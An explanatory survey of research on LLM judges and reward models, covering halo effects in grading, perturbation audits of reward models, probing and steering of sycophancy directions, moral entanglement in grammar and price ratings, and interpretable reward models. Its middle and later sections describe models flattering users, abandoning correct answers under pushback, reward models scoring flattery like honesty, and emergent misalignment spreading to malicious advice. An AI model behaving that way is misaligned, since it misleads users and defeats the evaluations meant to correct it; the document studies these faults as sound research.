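Measures of the same trait by different methods should agree, which Campbell and Fiske called convergent validity. The judge does tolerably on this test, with grades that correlate with people's at 0.60 for correctness and 0.65 for warmth. Measures of different traits should agree less, even when they come from the same method, and the judge fails this test. Its correctness grades correlate more strongly with its own warmth grades (0.85) than with people's correctness grades (0.60). People's grades for the two traits correlate at only 0.20, so the traits themselves can't easily explain the 0.85.

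The methods have to be independent for this to work, and two LLM judges may not be. Gehrmann asked Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5 whether an article supported a summary of it. The two models agreed 89% of the time, compared with 73% for human raters, yet a model trained for the task outperformed both. Two judges can agree because they make the same mistakes. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) relies mainly on human ratings of behaviour for this reason. A tester can also vary the wording or language of the questions, as *Coordinates of Capability* (2026) proposes, and check whether the measure of a trait stays the same.

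Often only one method is available. Researchers then use the heterotrait-monotrait ratio, or HTMT, which compares correlations between two criteria with correlations within each:

HTMT = average correlation between A and B / √(average correlation within A × average correlation within B)

The correlations are absolute values, computed between grades on different test questions. If the average correlation is 0.6 between correctness grades, 0.5 between style grades, and 0.5 between correctness and style grades, the ratio is 0.5 / √(0.6 × 0.5) = 0.91. Style grades here predict correctness grades as well as they predict each other, though a correlation of 0.5 may sound moderate.

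A common rule requires the ratio to be below 0.85. *Measuring AI Leadership* (2026), which develops a questionnaire for organisations, also requires the upper end of the 95% confidence interval to be below 0.90. As with human grades, a high ratio alone does not show a halo.

### Five criteria and an overall verdict

Feuer, Tseng and colleagues (2025), in *When Judgment Becomes Noise*, applied these ideas to Arena-Hard Auto, a benchmark of 500 difficult user questions in which an LLM judge compares each model's reply with a baseline model's. They tested GPT-4o-mini, GPT-3.5-Turbo, QwQ-32B and DeepSeek-R1-32B as judges. They instructed each judge to grade correctness, completeness, safety, conciseness and style separately, not to mix them, and then to give an overall verdict.

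The grades for most pairs of criteria had a rank correlation above 0.93. Feuer and colleagues call this factor collapse, meaning that the five criteria behave almost like one. Conciseness was the main exception, though they note that this was partly because it did not affect the overall verdict.

They also tested whether the overall verdict followed from the five grades. They fitted a formula that predicts the verdict as a weighted sum of the grades, then a more flexible one with squares and products of grades. The table shows how much of the variation in verdicts neither formula could explain.

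| Judge | Unexplained variation in the overall verdict |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 26.2% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo | 44.6% |
| QwQ-32B, with reasoning | 51.9% |
| QwQ-32B, without reasoning | 60.0–60.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, with reasoning | 70.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-32B, without reasoning | 87.4–90.5% |

These results concern different faults. High correlations between the grades suggest that the criteria may be entangled. A large unexplained share means that the verdict depends on something outside the rubric, or on chance. A judge can have either fault without the other. For example, it could grade five criteria distinctly and then issue a verdict unrelated to any of them. It could also give the same grade on all five and repeat it as the verdict, in which case the correlations would be 1 and nothing would be unexplained.

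Part of the unexplained share may come from data-processing errors. In the relevant runs, the researchers' software failed to extract about 13% to 17% of DeepSeek-R1-32B's grades and recorded them as "no preference". These errors can't account for a figure near 90%, but they make the judge look somewhat less coherent than it was.

After the benchmark turns verdicts into Elo ratings, the grades explain 99.8% of the variation even with the simple formula. Feuer and colleagues conclude that the ratings hide the judges' uncertainty. This is a fair warning to people who read leaderboards, but averaging over hundreds of questions also removes random error, which is why benchmarks ask so many. The near-perfect fit also proves little if each model supplies one point, because each set has only about a dozen models and the flexible formula has 20 terms.

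### Whether high correlations show confusion

The figure of 0.93 may only reflect that better models are better at everything. The models in the main comparison ranged from OPT-125M, a tiny model from 2022, to GPT-4. OPT-125M's replies are likely to be less correct, less complete and worse written than GPT-4's, so even a judge who graded each quality perfectly would report highly correlated grades.

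This effect can be strong even when the judge makes no errors. Suppose each model's correctness is its general ability plus an independent amount specific to correctness, and its style is the same ability plus an independent amount specific to style. If ability has a standard deviation of 4 across models and each specific amount has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between correctness and style is 16 / (16 + 1) = 0.94. Among models of similar ability, where the standard deviation of ability is 1, the correlation falls to 1 / (1 + 1) = 0.5.

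The objection applies fully if the correlations compare models. Feuer and colleagues' formulas suggest that they do, at least for HTMT, because the formulas treat the questions as test items and the models as test-takers. The judges' prompt also links correctness to conciseness by stating that short answers typically score higher on both.

The researchers checked whether grading all the criteria at once had caused the problem. When judges graded one criterion at a time, the scores changed dramatically but the ranking of models stayed much the same. They conclude that joint grading is not the cause, but the same result would equally be expected if some models were better on every criterion.

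To test for a halo effect, a tester has to first remove the real connection between the qualities. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) attempts this in an audit of 12 LLM judges grading student essays, with the main tests preregistered. The raw correlations between a judge's grades for different traits averaged between 0.48 and 0.79, but the paper attributes most of this to students who write well in several ways at once. After an adjustment for that, the average correlation was 0.264, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges.

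Human raters had a pooled figure of 0.148, which makes the judges look worse than people. But those raters had graded other essays with other scoring guides. On the same essays with the same guides, the comparison reversed:

| Essay set | 12 LLM judges, range | LLM judges, median | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

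No judge showed more halo than the worse of the two people on either set. So LLM judges do show halo, but much less than raw correlations suggest, and in this case mostly less than the people did.

This differs from the test on Arena-Hard Auto because essays are unlike assistants' replies, and no user is present for the writer to flatter. The judges that Feuer and colleagues used are also old by now, and nobody seems to have rerun their test with the leading judges of 2026. A rerun would be cheap, and it should use models of similar ability. Until then, the 0.93 is a good reason to check a judge's criteria but poor evidence of how badly it confuses them. The unexplained verdicts are harder to dismiss, because if better models were better at everything, the verdict would be easier to predict from the grades.

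### Controlled rewrites and Reward Auditor

Correlations are always open to such objections. The usual alternative is to have a language model rewrite a reply, for instance to make it warmer without changing its claims, and check whether the score rises.

Zang, Wei and colleagues (2026) turned this idea into a statistical test in *Reward Auditor* and applied it to 26 reward models, using material from RM-Bench. Five of their ten alterations change the prompt by adding quotation marks for emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, an irrelevant username, an irrelevant web link or typing errors. The other five change the replies by replacing words with synonyms, lengthening the text, adding Markdown structure, translating the text, or both translating and restructuring it.

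For each pair of replies, the test computes the Bradley-Terry probability that the better one wins, before and after the alteration, and records the fall. The effect size is the average fall divided by the standard deviation of the falls. For example, falls of 0.10, 0.05, 0.20 and 0.05 have an average of 0.10 and a standard deviation of about 0.07, so the effect size is about 1.4.

To judge whether chance could produce this, the test randomly assigns a plus or minus sign to each fall and recalculates the result, repeating this many times. Four falls allow 16 patterns of signs, and only the original pattern gives a result this high, so the probability is 1 in 16. A further correction accounts for the false positives expected from running ten tests on each model.

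On chat prompts, 22 of the 26 reward models showed at least one significant fall. Changes to the replies did more damage than changes to the prompt, and translation and synonyms did the most. The model that led RewardBench 2 had effect sizes of 0.55 for translation and 0.45 for synonyms, so its high accuracy did not make its judgements stable. However, effect size reflects how consistent a fall is as well as how severe it is. A fall of 1 percentage point with a standard deviation of 2 gives the same effect size as a fall of 20 points with a standard deviation of 40.

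Zang and colleagues then chose ten of the reward models, five that had done well in the audit and five that had done badly. For each, they trained one assistant on clean material and another on altered material, and had GPT-5 compare the two. Reward models with worse audit results tended to produce assistants that the alterations harmed more, with a rank correlation of −0.881. This is encouraging, but choosing models from the extremes tends to inflate a correlation, and the prompts came from the dataset used in the audit.

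The audit is less suited to finding substitution because it alters both replies in a pair. If a scorer gives a fixed bonus to any long reply, lengthening both adds the same bonus to each, and the probability doesn't change. RM-Bench detects this fault because it compares a long wrong reply with a short correct one. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B-v0.2 had no significant falls in the chat audit, but its accuracy on RM-Bench's hard comparisons is 42.1% across all four subjects.

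A more serious weakness of rewriting is that a change meant to affect one quality often affects others. Zang and colleagues lengthen replies by making them more detailed and structured, so a change in score could come from the length, the structure or the added detail. They introduce the altered replies as equivalent in meaning, but when discussing the results they write that synonyms and translation alter a reply's "semantic core". If the meaning did change, a drop in confidence might be correct.

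*RATE* (2024) demonstrates the problem by having a language model rewrite replies to change their sentiment, then rewrite them again to change it back. The rewards do not return to their original values, as they would if the rewrites affected only sentiment, because the model also changes things like grammar and tone. One remedy is to compare replies rewritten once with replies rewritten twice, so that both contain the rewriter's unintended changes. This helps only if those changes affect both rewards equally. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, which trains on such rewrites, says ideal ones are intractable and uses approximations.

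To test whether a reward model or judge favors agreement, a tester can keep the replies "The margin is 30%" and "The margin is 43%" word for word and change only the figure that the user proposes. Each reply's correctness, length and tone then stay the same, so any change in the gap between the two scores comes from the user's stated view. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends varying the user's position in this way and measuring agreement separately from correctness, because an evaluator that checks for surface agreement may mistake politeness for endorsement.

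The method is less decisive for the bread plan as a whole. The plan's merits are the same whether the user writes "I think this can't fail" or "I'm close to giving up", but the most helpful reply might differ. A scorer that scored encouragement higher in the second case would be responding to the user's words, and many people would think that right.

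## Whether language models represent different values separately

The tests described so far use only a model's scores, so they can show that the scores mix two qualities, but not where in the model the mixing happens. A judge that gives warm replies high grades for correctness may not represent correctness separately. Or its activations may represent correctness separately, while its grades also depend on something else. To find out which, researchers examine the activations and then change them. Most have done this with ordinary language models, which developers also use as the starting point for reward models.

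### Directions, probes and interventions

The earlier way of finding a direction, by subtracting one average from another, is called difference in means. A linear probe finds its direction by training instead. It is a small classifier that computes

probability of the property = sigmoid(w · h + b)

Here h is the list of activations, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and the dot is the sum of products used earlier to measure position along a direction. Training adjusts w and b until the probabilities fit labelled examples, and w then serves as a direction. Researchers often grade a direction by its AUC, the chance that a random example with the property scores above a random example without it. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect.

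In a transfer test, researchers train a probe on one kind of example and try it on another. If a probe trained on flattery about poems also detects flattery about business plans, the model may represent both kinds of flattery in a similar way. Or the probe may be detecting surface features that the examples share, such as exclamation marks.

Ablation and steering each have a simple formula. If d is a direction of length 1,

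ablation: new h = h − α × (h · d) × d

steering: new h = h + α × d

Suppose h = (3, 1) and d = (0.6, 0.8), so that h · d = 2.6. Ablation with α = 1 gives (1.44, −1.08), which has no component along d. Ablation with α = 2 gives (−0.12, −3.16), whose component along d is −2.6, so the larger setting reverses the property instead of removing it.

The standard for calling two processes separate comes from neuropsychology. A patient who can't recognise faces but still recognises objects might only show that faces are harder to recognise. A second patient with the opposite problem rules that out, and the pair is called a double dissociation. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn, 2026) applies this standard to language models, counting two behaviours as separate only if changing either one leaves the other intact.

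Interventions matter because a probe can detect information that is of little use for controlling the model. Genadi, Nwadike and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Hides Linearly in the Attention Heads*, asked Google's Gemma 3 4B factual questions and then challenged its answers. Probes on its feed-forward layers, which process each token separately, could tell with up to 97.3% accuracy whether the model had abandoned a correct answer. But when those probes were used for steering, the model was correct after the challenge only 39.6% of the time, compared with 42.6% without steering and 45.1% with steering in a random direction. Steering a few attention heads, the components that carry information between tokens, raised this to 53.6%. Differences of a few points may be noise, but the feed-forward probes clearly did not provide control over the model, despite detecting abandoned answers almost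 perfectly.

### Morality in ratings of grammar and price

The value-entanglement study by Cho and colleagues is the most direct test of whether models represent different kinds of good separately. It uses 17 actions, seven moral, three neutral and seven immoral, ranging from donating a kidney to attacking a crowded venue. Each action is written in four versions with increasing numbers of grammatical errors, down to "I donating me kidney four save stranger lifes," so morality and grammar vary independently across the 68 sentences. A second set of 68 sentences keeps the grammar intact and adds an irrelevant object at four price levels. In the kidney donation sentences, for example, the nurse's watch ranges from a cheap Casio to a Patek Philippe.

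Separate groups of people rated the first set for morality and for grammar, which rules out a halo effect within any one rater. The models' own ratings of morality and grammar correlated at 0.46 for Qwen2.5 7B and 0.40 for Gemma 3 27B, compared with the human correlation of 0.05 mentioned earlier.

The table compares the models' grammar ratings with human ratings of grammar, which they should follow, and with human ratings of morality. It compares their price ratings with the logarithm of the retail price, which they should follow, and with ratings of how moral the action is.

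| Model | Grammar ratings and grammar | Grammar ratings and morality | Price ratings and price | Price ratings and morality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.72 | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 0.84 | 0.37 | 0.56 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.81 | 0.14 |
| Qwen3 14B | 0.96 | 0.11 | 0.30 | 0.76 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.70 | 0.56 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.96 | 0.09 | 0.89 | 0.05 |
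| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.98 | 0.06 | 0.94 | 0.00 |

Morality accounts for about 20% of the variation in Qwen2.5 7B's grammar ratings (0.45 squared). When the model rates the price of an item such as a watch, the morality of the owner's conduct accounts for about 53% of the variation, while the actual price accounts for only 9%.

Other models do the task almost perfectly, so learning from text doesn't inevitably cause the confusion. The effect on grammar tends to appear in open models, but there are exceptions. GPT-3.5, a closed model, has one of the strongest effects, while GPT-OSS 20B, whose weights are public, has almost none.

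A model can also show one confusion with little of the other. Morality affects Gemma 3 27B's grammar ratings but hardly affects its prices, and Qwen3 14B shows the reverse pattern. This double dissociation between models counts against the idea that they all rate things on one general scale of goodness.

The influence runs only from morality to the other values. In these models, moral ratings correlated with human moral ratings at 0.97 or higher, and neither bad grammar nor expensive objects visibly affected them. Morality may be a stronger signal than the others, but the sentences could also contribute to this pattern, because an attack on a crowd is extremely immoral while a misplaced plural is a minor error. A fairer comparison would pair slight moral differences with severe grammatical errors.

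The price task also has a poorly designed scale, which runs from near $0 at −10 to $1,000,000 or more at +10. If the steps are equal, a $7,500 watch belongs at −9.85 and a $25 one at almost exactly −10. A model has to use a different scale to separate them clearly. If it doesn't, its ratings will vary little with price, and any influence from morality will be large by comparison. Several models did separate them, so the scale alone doesn't explain why others failed, but it may exaggerate how badly those models confuse price with morality.

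### What happened when researchers reversed the moral direction

Cho and colleagues looked for the confusion inside the models by finding directions for morality, grammar and price from separate examples, using difference in means. They then measured how far each test sentence lay along each direction. At layer 21 of Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and grammatical directions correlated at 0.75, though the test sentences were built to vary morality and grammar independently.

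The researchers next intervened on the moral direction while the model rated grammar. Intervening in the middle layers moved its ratings closer to human ones. The same intervention during the price task raised the correlation with actual prices from 0.20 to 0.55 at the best layer. Ratings of animal sizes, used as a control, showed no consistent change. These results are good evidence that moral information was interfering with the other judgements, because disturbing it would not otherwise make them more accurate.

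The finding that removing the moral direction repairs the model is weaker evidence. Ordinary ablation, with α = 1, did not work reliably, so the researchers used α = 2, which reverses the direction. If the price rating is the true price signal plus a moral signal that arrives through several layers, reversing the moral signal at one layer could cancel what arrives through the others. The rating would then improve only because two errors offset each other. The intervention's effect also varied from layer to layer, and it lowered the correlation between the model's moral ratings and human norms from 0.92 to 0.68, so it would be impractical to leave on.

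The activations don't always match the ratings. For Qwen2.5 7B, positions along the moral and price directions correlated at 0.37 in an early layer and −0.80 in a middle one. The other two models tested most closely, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral Small 24B, also showed a reversal. If moral goodness and high price shared a direction, the correlation should stay positive. It is unclear why it turns negative even though the final ratings still associate virtue with value.

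### Rarity, crowding and the word "good"

Immoral and ungrammatical sentences are both rare in ordinary text, so a model might give them low scores for that reason. Cho and colleagues tested this with perplexity, a measure of how improbable a string of words is under the model. In Qwen2.5 7B, perplexity correlated at −0.589 with grammar ratings but only −0.149 with moral ratings.

They then computed a partial correlation, which estimates how closely moral and grammar ratings would agree with perplexity held constant. The paper reports it as .0491 with p < .001, but a correlation that small could not be that significant with 68 sentences. Applying the usual formula to the other reported figures gives about 0.47, so the intended value is very likely 0.491. In a version of the test that matched perplexity across levels of grammar, the correlation was 0.40. Rarity therefore doesn't explain the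 effect, at least in this model.

Another possible explanation is superposition, in which a model stores more concepts than it has dimensions. A space has only as many mutually perpendicular directions as it has dimensions, so some concepts must overlap and interfere. Cho and colleagues argue against this explanation because larger models are no less entangled. Across models, the correlation between the number of parameters and the strength of the effect was 0.03 for grammar and −0.08 for price. For model width, the number of dimensions available, the correlation was −0.05 for grammar and −0.10 for price.

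This argument is only suggestive. Larger models may also learn more concepts, so extra width need not reduce crowding. The comparison is also imprecise. If it covers about two dozen models, a correlation near zero is compatible with a true correlation of roughly 0.4 in either direction. A better reason to doubt the crowding explanation is that crowding alone doesn't explain why morality would interfere with grammar and price but not with the size of animals.

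Cho and colleagues suspect that the overlap comes from language itself. People call deeds, sentences and bargains "good", so a model that learns to predict text may represent the things the word describes in overlapping ways. The team found that moral directions correlated with both grammatical and economic ones in the base versions of three models, which had been trained on text but not to follow instructions. Preference training is therefore not necessary for the overlap, although it could still strengthen it. This evidence concerns activations, and base models might not give equally confused ratings.

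The shared word "good" could explain the results in base models, but it does not explain why influence runs only from morality to the other values, or why price and morality are opposed in the middle layers. It also does not explain why some models show no confusion in their ratings, since nearly all language models learn from text that uses "good" in every sense. Nobody has tested the idea directly. One could train small models on text in which different words replace the moral, grammatical and economic uses of "good", and see whether the overlap disappears. A simpler check would be to reword the price task, in which the model is asked for "the value of the purchasable good".

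### Agreement, truth and praise

The results for sycophancy are more encouraging. Using their agreement grid, Vennemeyer and colleagues found directions for sycophantic agreement, genuine agreement and praise in nine sets of sums and simple facts. In the early layers of Qwen3 30B, the directions for genuine and sycophantic agreement were practically the same, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then rose somewhat from layer 30. The praise direction's similarity to each of the other two stayed below 0.2 throughout.

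Early layers thus represent whether the reply agrees with the user, and later layers also represent whether it should. The researchers then steered with each direction in turn. The table shows, in percentage points, the average change across layers in the targeted behaviour and the largest change in either of the other two.

| Model | Direction | Change in target | Largest other change |
|---|---|---|---|
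| Qwen3 30B | Sycophantic agreement | 16.6 | 1.0 |
| Qwen3 30B | Genuine agreement | 8.7 | 0.4 |
| Qwen3 30B | Praise | 9.3 | 0.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Sycophantic agreement | 7.1 | 0.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Genuine agreement | 7.6 | 2.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | Praise | 38.8 | 7.9 |

This meets the double-dissociation standard well, although steering praise in Llama has some side effects. Steering also remained selective when the researchers first removed the other two behaviours' directions. Reducing flattery may therefore leave false agreement unchanged, and vice versa.

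Earlier researchers steered "sycophancy" with one direction, but this could work even if the model represents different sycophantic behaviours separately. A direction found from mixed examples overlaps with each behaviour's direction. If two behaviours' directions are at right angles and equally strong, their average has a cosine similarity of 0.71 with both, so steering along it will increase both behaviours.

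It is less clear that sycophantic agreement has a mechanism of its own. Suppose that a layer records only whether the reply agrees with the user, with strength A, and whether the reply is true, with strength T, along directions at right angles. If all four cells of the grid are equally common, difference in means gives a sycophantic direction of "agrees minus true" and a genuine direction of "agrees plus true". Their cosine similarity is

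(A² − T²) / (A² + T²)

This is 0.99 when T is 7% of A and 0.07 when T is 93% of A. A growing record of what is true would then be enough to produce the divergence that Vennemeyer and colleagues observed.

Selective steering could arise in the same way. Adding "agrees minus true" pushes the model towards agreement and towards falsehood. Both pushes favour agreeing when the user is wrong, but they oppose each other and may cancel when the user is right. The model would still have the information that matters most to a developer, which is what distinguishes agreeing with a correct user from agreeing with a mistaken one, but there would be no separate sycophancy module to remove.

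This simple account predicts that directions for sycophancy and for truth overlap considerably. Genadi and colleagues report only limited overlap between their sycophancy direction and "truthful" directions from earlier work, which is evidence against the account. However, they studied different models and looked at answers that the models abandoned when challenged. Measuring all three directions in the same model would be more informative than either comparison.

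The separation is also less clear outside the controlled examples. Vennemeyer and colleagues steered Qwen3 30B on questions that invite common misconceptions, such as what lies under Denver's airport. Steering for sycophantic agreement changed its target 4.5 times as much as other behaviour, and steering for genuine agreement 2.9 times. In longer conversations, adding the sycophantic direction made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 for the genuine one. But the two directions increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10. Neither test was designed to elicit praise, so the lack of any effect on praise is weak evidence that praise is represented separately.

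### One sycophancy or several

Only some models seem to also distinguish between kinds of false or unwarranted agreement. Baez and colleagues compared sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In the factual conversations, the user makes a false claim, the assistant corrects it, and the user insists with a phrase such as "No, that's not right." In the opinion conversations, the assistant takes a neutral position and the user pushes back in the same way. A reply is sycophantic if the assistant then adopts the user's view.

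They trained one probe on each type and tested both probes on both types:

| Model | Trained on facts, tested on facts | Trained on facts, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on opinions | Trained on opinions, tested on facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.98 | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.87 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.92 | 0.70 |

Probes transfer well in Gemma but poorly in Llama. The factual and opinion steering directions are also similar in Gemma, with a cosine similarity of +0.84, but not in Llama, where it is −0.11. Steering with either direction changed both behaviours by large amounts in Gemma. In Llama, the opinion direction could vary the rate of giving way on opinions by 59 points, compared with 19 for the factual direction.

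Gemma may appear to represent sycophancy about facts and opinions together partly because it uses stock phrases. A classifier that looked only at the words of the replies did nearly as well as the probes, with AUCs of 0.97 for facts and 0.91 for opinions. If Gemma begins every sycophantic reply with something like "You are absolutely right", a probe could learn the phrase and work on both types. The steering results weaken this concern, though steering might also promote the phrase. Even in Gemma, another probe could perfectly separate sycophantic replies about facts from those about opinions, so the model does represent the difference, although its sycophancy lies along much the same direction in both cases.

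Each cosine similarity also comes from a single layer, 18 in Gemma and 10 in Llama. The choice of layer can matter a great deal, since the similarity between genuine and sycophantic agreement fell from 0.99 to 0.07 across the layers of one model.

The distinction had some practical value in Llama. The model still gave way 11% of the time on facts and 14% on opinions when it was steered against one combined direction as strongly as possible without harming the quality of its replies too much. Steering against the two directions with separate strengths lowered these rates to 9% and 7%.

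In *Gotta Catch them all*, Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026) divide sycophancy by apparent motive: keeping things warm, winning approval or avoiding conflict. They gave Gemma 2 9B a persona for each motive, plus a neutral one, and presented it with 948 situations involving social pressure. Probes could identify the persona perfectly from layer 14 onwards, but an LLM judge that read the replies chose the correct condition out of five only 57.8% of the time.

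This contrast is less striking than it looks, because the researchers took the activations at the end of the prompt, which contains a description of the persona that the judge never saw. They therefore wrote 80 further scenarios without personas, 60 of them meant to induce one of the three modes. Probes still identified the mode with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But each mode had its own kind of scenario, such as a vulnerable friend or a hostile colleague, so the probe may have recognised the scenario rather than the mode. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that regularities in the text could explain the separation. At layer 18, a probe trained on the personas was 35% accurate on the new scenarios, barely better than guessing. After the researchers corrected for a general shift between the two sets, its accuracy was 58% at layer 18 and 82% at layer 22.

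More usefully, the study found that the modes share a main direction and differ along weaker ones. Adding the eight main directions for approval-seeking to a neutral run reproduced an average of 98% of the change in behaviour. Yet removing the directions for any mode accounted for less than 7% of the layer's effect on the output. The model evidently has other ways to produce the behaviour, so removing a direction that can cause sycophancy won't necessarily stop it.

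### Shared directions in emergent misalignment

If different kinds of bad behaviour share a direction, training one could strengthen the others. *Emergent misalignment* (Betley et al., 2025) described such an effect. According to Cho and colleagues' summary, models fine-tuned on one narrow kind of harm, such as writing unsafe code, also began to do harmful things they had not been trained to do, such as giving malicious advice.

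Cho and colleagues also cite *Convergent linear representations of emergent misalignment* (Anna Soligo and colleagues, 2025) as evidence that a single direction may underlie much of this varied misbehaviour. To see why that would matter, suppose that fine-tuning moves a model's activations 5 units along its direction for unsafe code. If the direction for malicious advice has a cosine similarity of 0.8 with that direction, the activations also move 4 units along it. If the two directions are at right angles, the activations don't move along the malicious-advice direction at all.

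Cho and colleagues suggest that the directions are already close before fine-tuning, because the model has learned overlapping representations of different kinds of badness. This would connect emergent misalignment to their own results. Fine-tuning may instead create the shared direction, for instance by teaching the model to play a generally malicious character. These explanations can be tested against each other, because if the overlap comes first, the cosine similarities in the original model should predict which bad behaviours will spread. Cho and colleagues plan to study the connection but have not yet done so.

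### How separate information can produce mixed judgements

The evidence of entanglement and the evidence of separation conflict less than they seem to, because a model can store two values separately and still mix them in its output. Suppose a model stores a sentence's grammar and morality separately, as g and m, which are independent and have equal variance. A probe can read either one perfectly, and ablating one leaves the other intact. If the model's grammar rating is g + 0.5m, that rating correlates with grammar at 0.89 and with morality at 0.45. The figures for Qwen2.5 72B are 0.84 and 0.37, so a fully separate representation could produce roughly the confusion that Cho and colleagues found. Removing m would make the rating follow grammar exactly, much as their intervention improved the real ratings.

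This can't be the full explanation, because positions along the moral and grammatical directions were correlated inside the models too. But averaging doesn't always find the direction that best isolates a property, so a model can have one grammar direction that partly aligns with morality and another that doesn't.

The studies also mostly examined different models. Vennemeyer and colleagues found separate directions in Qwen3, Llama and GPT-OSS 20B. In GPT-OSS 20B, morality also hardly affects ratings of grammar or price. In Gemma 3 12B, giving way on facts and giving way on opinions share a direction, and Cho and colleagues report entangled values. Two matches are weak evidence, but they suggest that some model families generally keep values more separate than others do.

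To tell whether the differences lie between model families or between values, researchers would have to run the crossed sentences and the agreement grid on the same models, at every layer, and steer each value while measuring all the others. If the differences lie between families, a model that separates agreement from praise should also separate grammar from morality, whereas if they lie between values, the same pairs should be hard to separate in every model. A probe trained on fully crossed examples would also show whether models whose ratings conflate values still represent grammar separately.

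### Why separate directions do not show what training rewards

Training may not use a distinction even if the model represents it perfectly. Suppose a model's activations perfectly distinguish the bread seller's right figure (30%) from the wrong one (43%), and the model agrees with each half the time. With β = 1, rewarding agreement raises the agreement rate to 73% for both figures, as before. If the reward is instead 1 for a correct reply and 0 for a wrong one, agreement rises to 73% for the right figure and falls to 27% for the wrong one.

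The model starts with the same representation both times, and only the reward differs. A model that can tell true claims from false ones will still learn to endorse the false ones if the reward is the same for agreeing with either. Representing true and false claims separately is therefore not enough for the model to learn to endorse only the true ones, though it is necessary, because a model with identical activations for both could not respond to them differently.

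The sycophancy studies also examined models only after training. A direction found then may have existed before training or been created by it, and neither would show that the reward depended on that direction. A direct test would be to train copies of one model on the two rewards above and track both the directions and the behaviour. If the directions stay equally distinct in both copies but false agreement rises in only one, the reward caused the rise, and better representations would not have prevented it.

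## What reward models represent inside

To turn a language model into a reward model, developers usually remove the part that predicts the next token and put a single list of weights in its place. Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a set of software tools for examining reward models, writes the resulting score as

r = w · h + b

Here h is the list of activations that the last layer produces at the final token of the reply, w is the list of weights and b is a constant. In Skywork-Reward-Llama-3.1-8B-v0.2, a widely used reward model, h has 4,096 entries. The score depends only on how far h lies along w, so h can change along 4,095 independent directions, all at right angles to w, without changing the score.

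As in the earlier example with correctness and agreement, suppose that h has just two entries, this time honesty and flattery, and that w = (1, 1) and b = 0. Three replies about the bread plan might then score as follows:

| Reply | h (honesty, flattery) | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Explains the flaw in the forecast, with no praise | (3, 0) | 3 |
| Mentions the flaw and praises the plan a little | (2, 1) | 3 |
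| Praises the plan and leaves out the flaw | (0, 3) | 3 |

A policy can replace a unit of honesty with a unit of flattery without losing reward, even though h still represents the two separately. A developer could fix this by changing only w, either to (1, 0) to ignore flattery or to (1, −1) to penalise it. If the network had stored only the sum of honesty and flattery, no choice of w could separate them, and the developer would have to retrain the rest of the network.

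Training on comparisons doesn't determine whether a reward model represents honesty and flattery separately. The loss depends only on the score, so it doesn't favor separate representations if the comparisons never require them. But the language model that the reward model starts from may already have them, and training may preserve them.

### Contributions to the score and causes of the score

Each layer of the network adds to h, so the score is also a sum, with one term for each part of the network. A model with 32 layers has 65 terms, two per layer and one for the input. The parts with the largest terms may not be the ones that determine the score.

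Nadaf tested this on about 695 pairs of replies from RewardBench. The test swapped the activations of each part of the network between the preferred and the rejected reply, reran the rest of the model and measured how far the score moved. The rank correlation between a part's term in the sum and the effect of swapping it was −0.256 in the Skywork model and −0.027 in ArmoRM, a reward model that combines 19 objectives. A larger term therefore didn't mean a larger effect. The sum leaves out a part's influence on later layers, which can amplify its output or make up for its absence.

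Nadaf also multiplied the activations at each layer by w to see where the gap between the two replies appears. In the Skywork model, the gap reached half its final size only about 90% of the way through the network. In ArmoRM, it did so between 64% and 78%, depending on the kind of comparison. Earlier layers may still hold the relevant information along directions other than w.

### Sparse autoencoders

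To look for properties in h without deciding beforehand what they are, researchers use a sparse autoencoder, a small network that rewrites a list of activations as a combination of a few active features. A common version works in two steps:

z = TopK(E(h − c))

reconstructed h = Dz + c

The matrix E turns h into a much longer list of feature strengths. TopK keeps the K largest and sets the others to zero. Each column of the matrix D is the direction for one feature, and c is a list of numbers that doesn't depend on h. Training adjusts E, D and c to make the reconstruction as close to h as possible. Because only a few features can be active at once, researchers hope that each will stand for one recognisable thing. They name a feature by reading the texts that activate it most, or have a language model do so.

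This is appealing for a reward model because the score becomes approximately a sum over features. Feature i, with strength zᵢ and direction dᵢ, adds zᵢ × (w · dᵢ) to the score. If the feature really represented flattery, w · dᵢ would be the number of points each unit of flattery adds.

An autoencoder that reproduces h well overall may still lose a small component that w weights heavily. *IR³* (2026), which uses such a sum as an auditing scorecard, therefore adds a second term to the training loss to penalise errors along w.

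### SARM, a reward built from features

Zhang, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder*, avoid the approximation by making the features part of the reward model. Their design, SARM, keeps the first half of a Llama 3 model, attaches an autoencoder's encoder and computes

r = z₁w₁ + z₂w₂ + … + z_M w_M

The autoencoder was first trained on 50 million passages of web text, using only the last token of each sentence because the activations there tend to reflect the whole sentence. The encoder was then frozen, and the layers below it and the weights were trained on about 80,000 preference pairs. The larger version has 65,536 features, of which at most 192 are active for any one reply.

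GPT-4o named the features from texts that activated them. The weights are tiny because many features add up.

| GPT-4o's label | Weight (× 10⁻⁴) | One text that activates the feature |
|---|---|---|
| Calculations and programming | +8.01 | A chemistry problem ending in a boxed answer |
| Ethical considerations | +7.06 | "If you have any other questions or requests, feel free to ask." |
| Derogatory and offensive | −8.28 | A mild joke about three nationalities in a bar |
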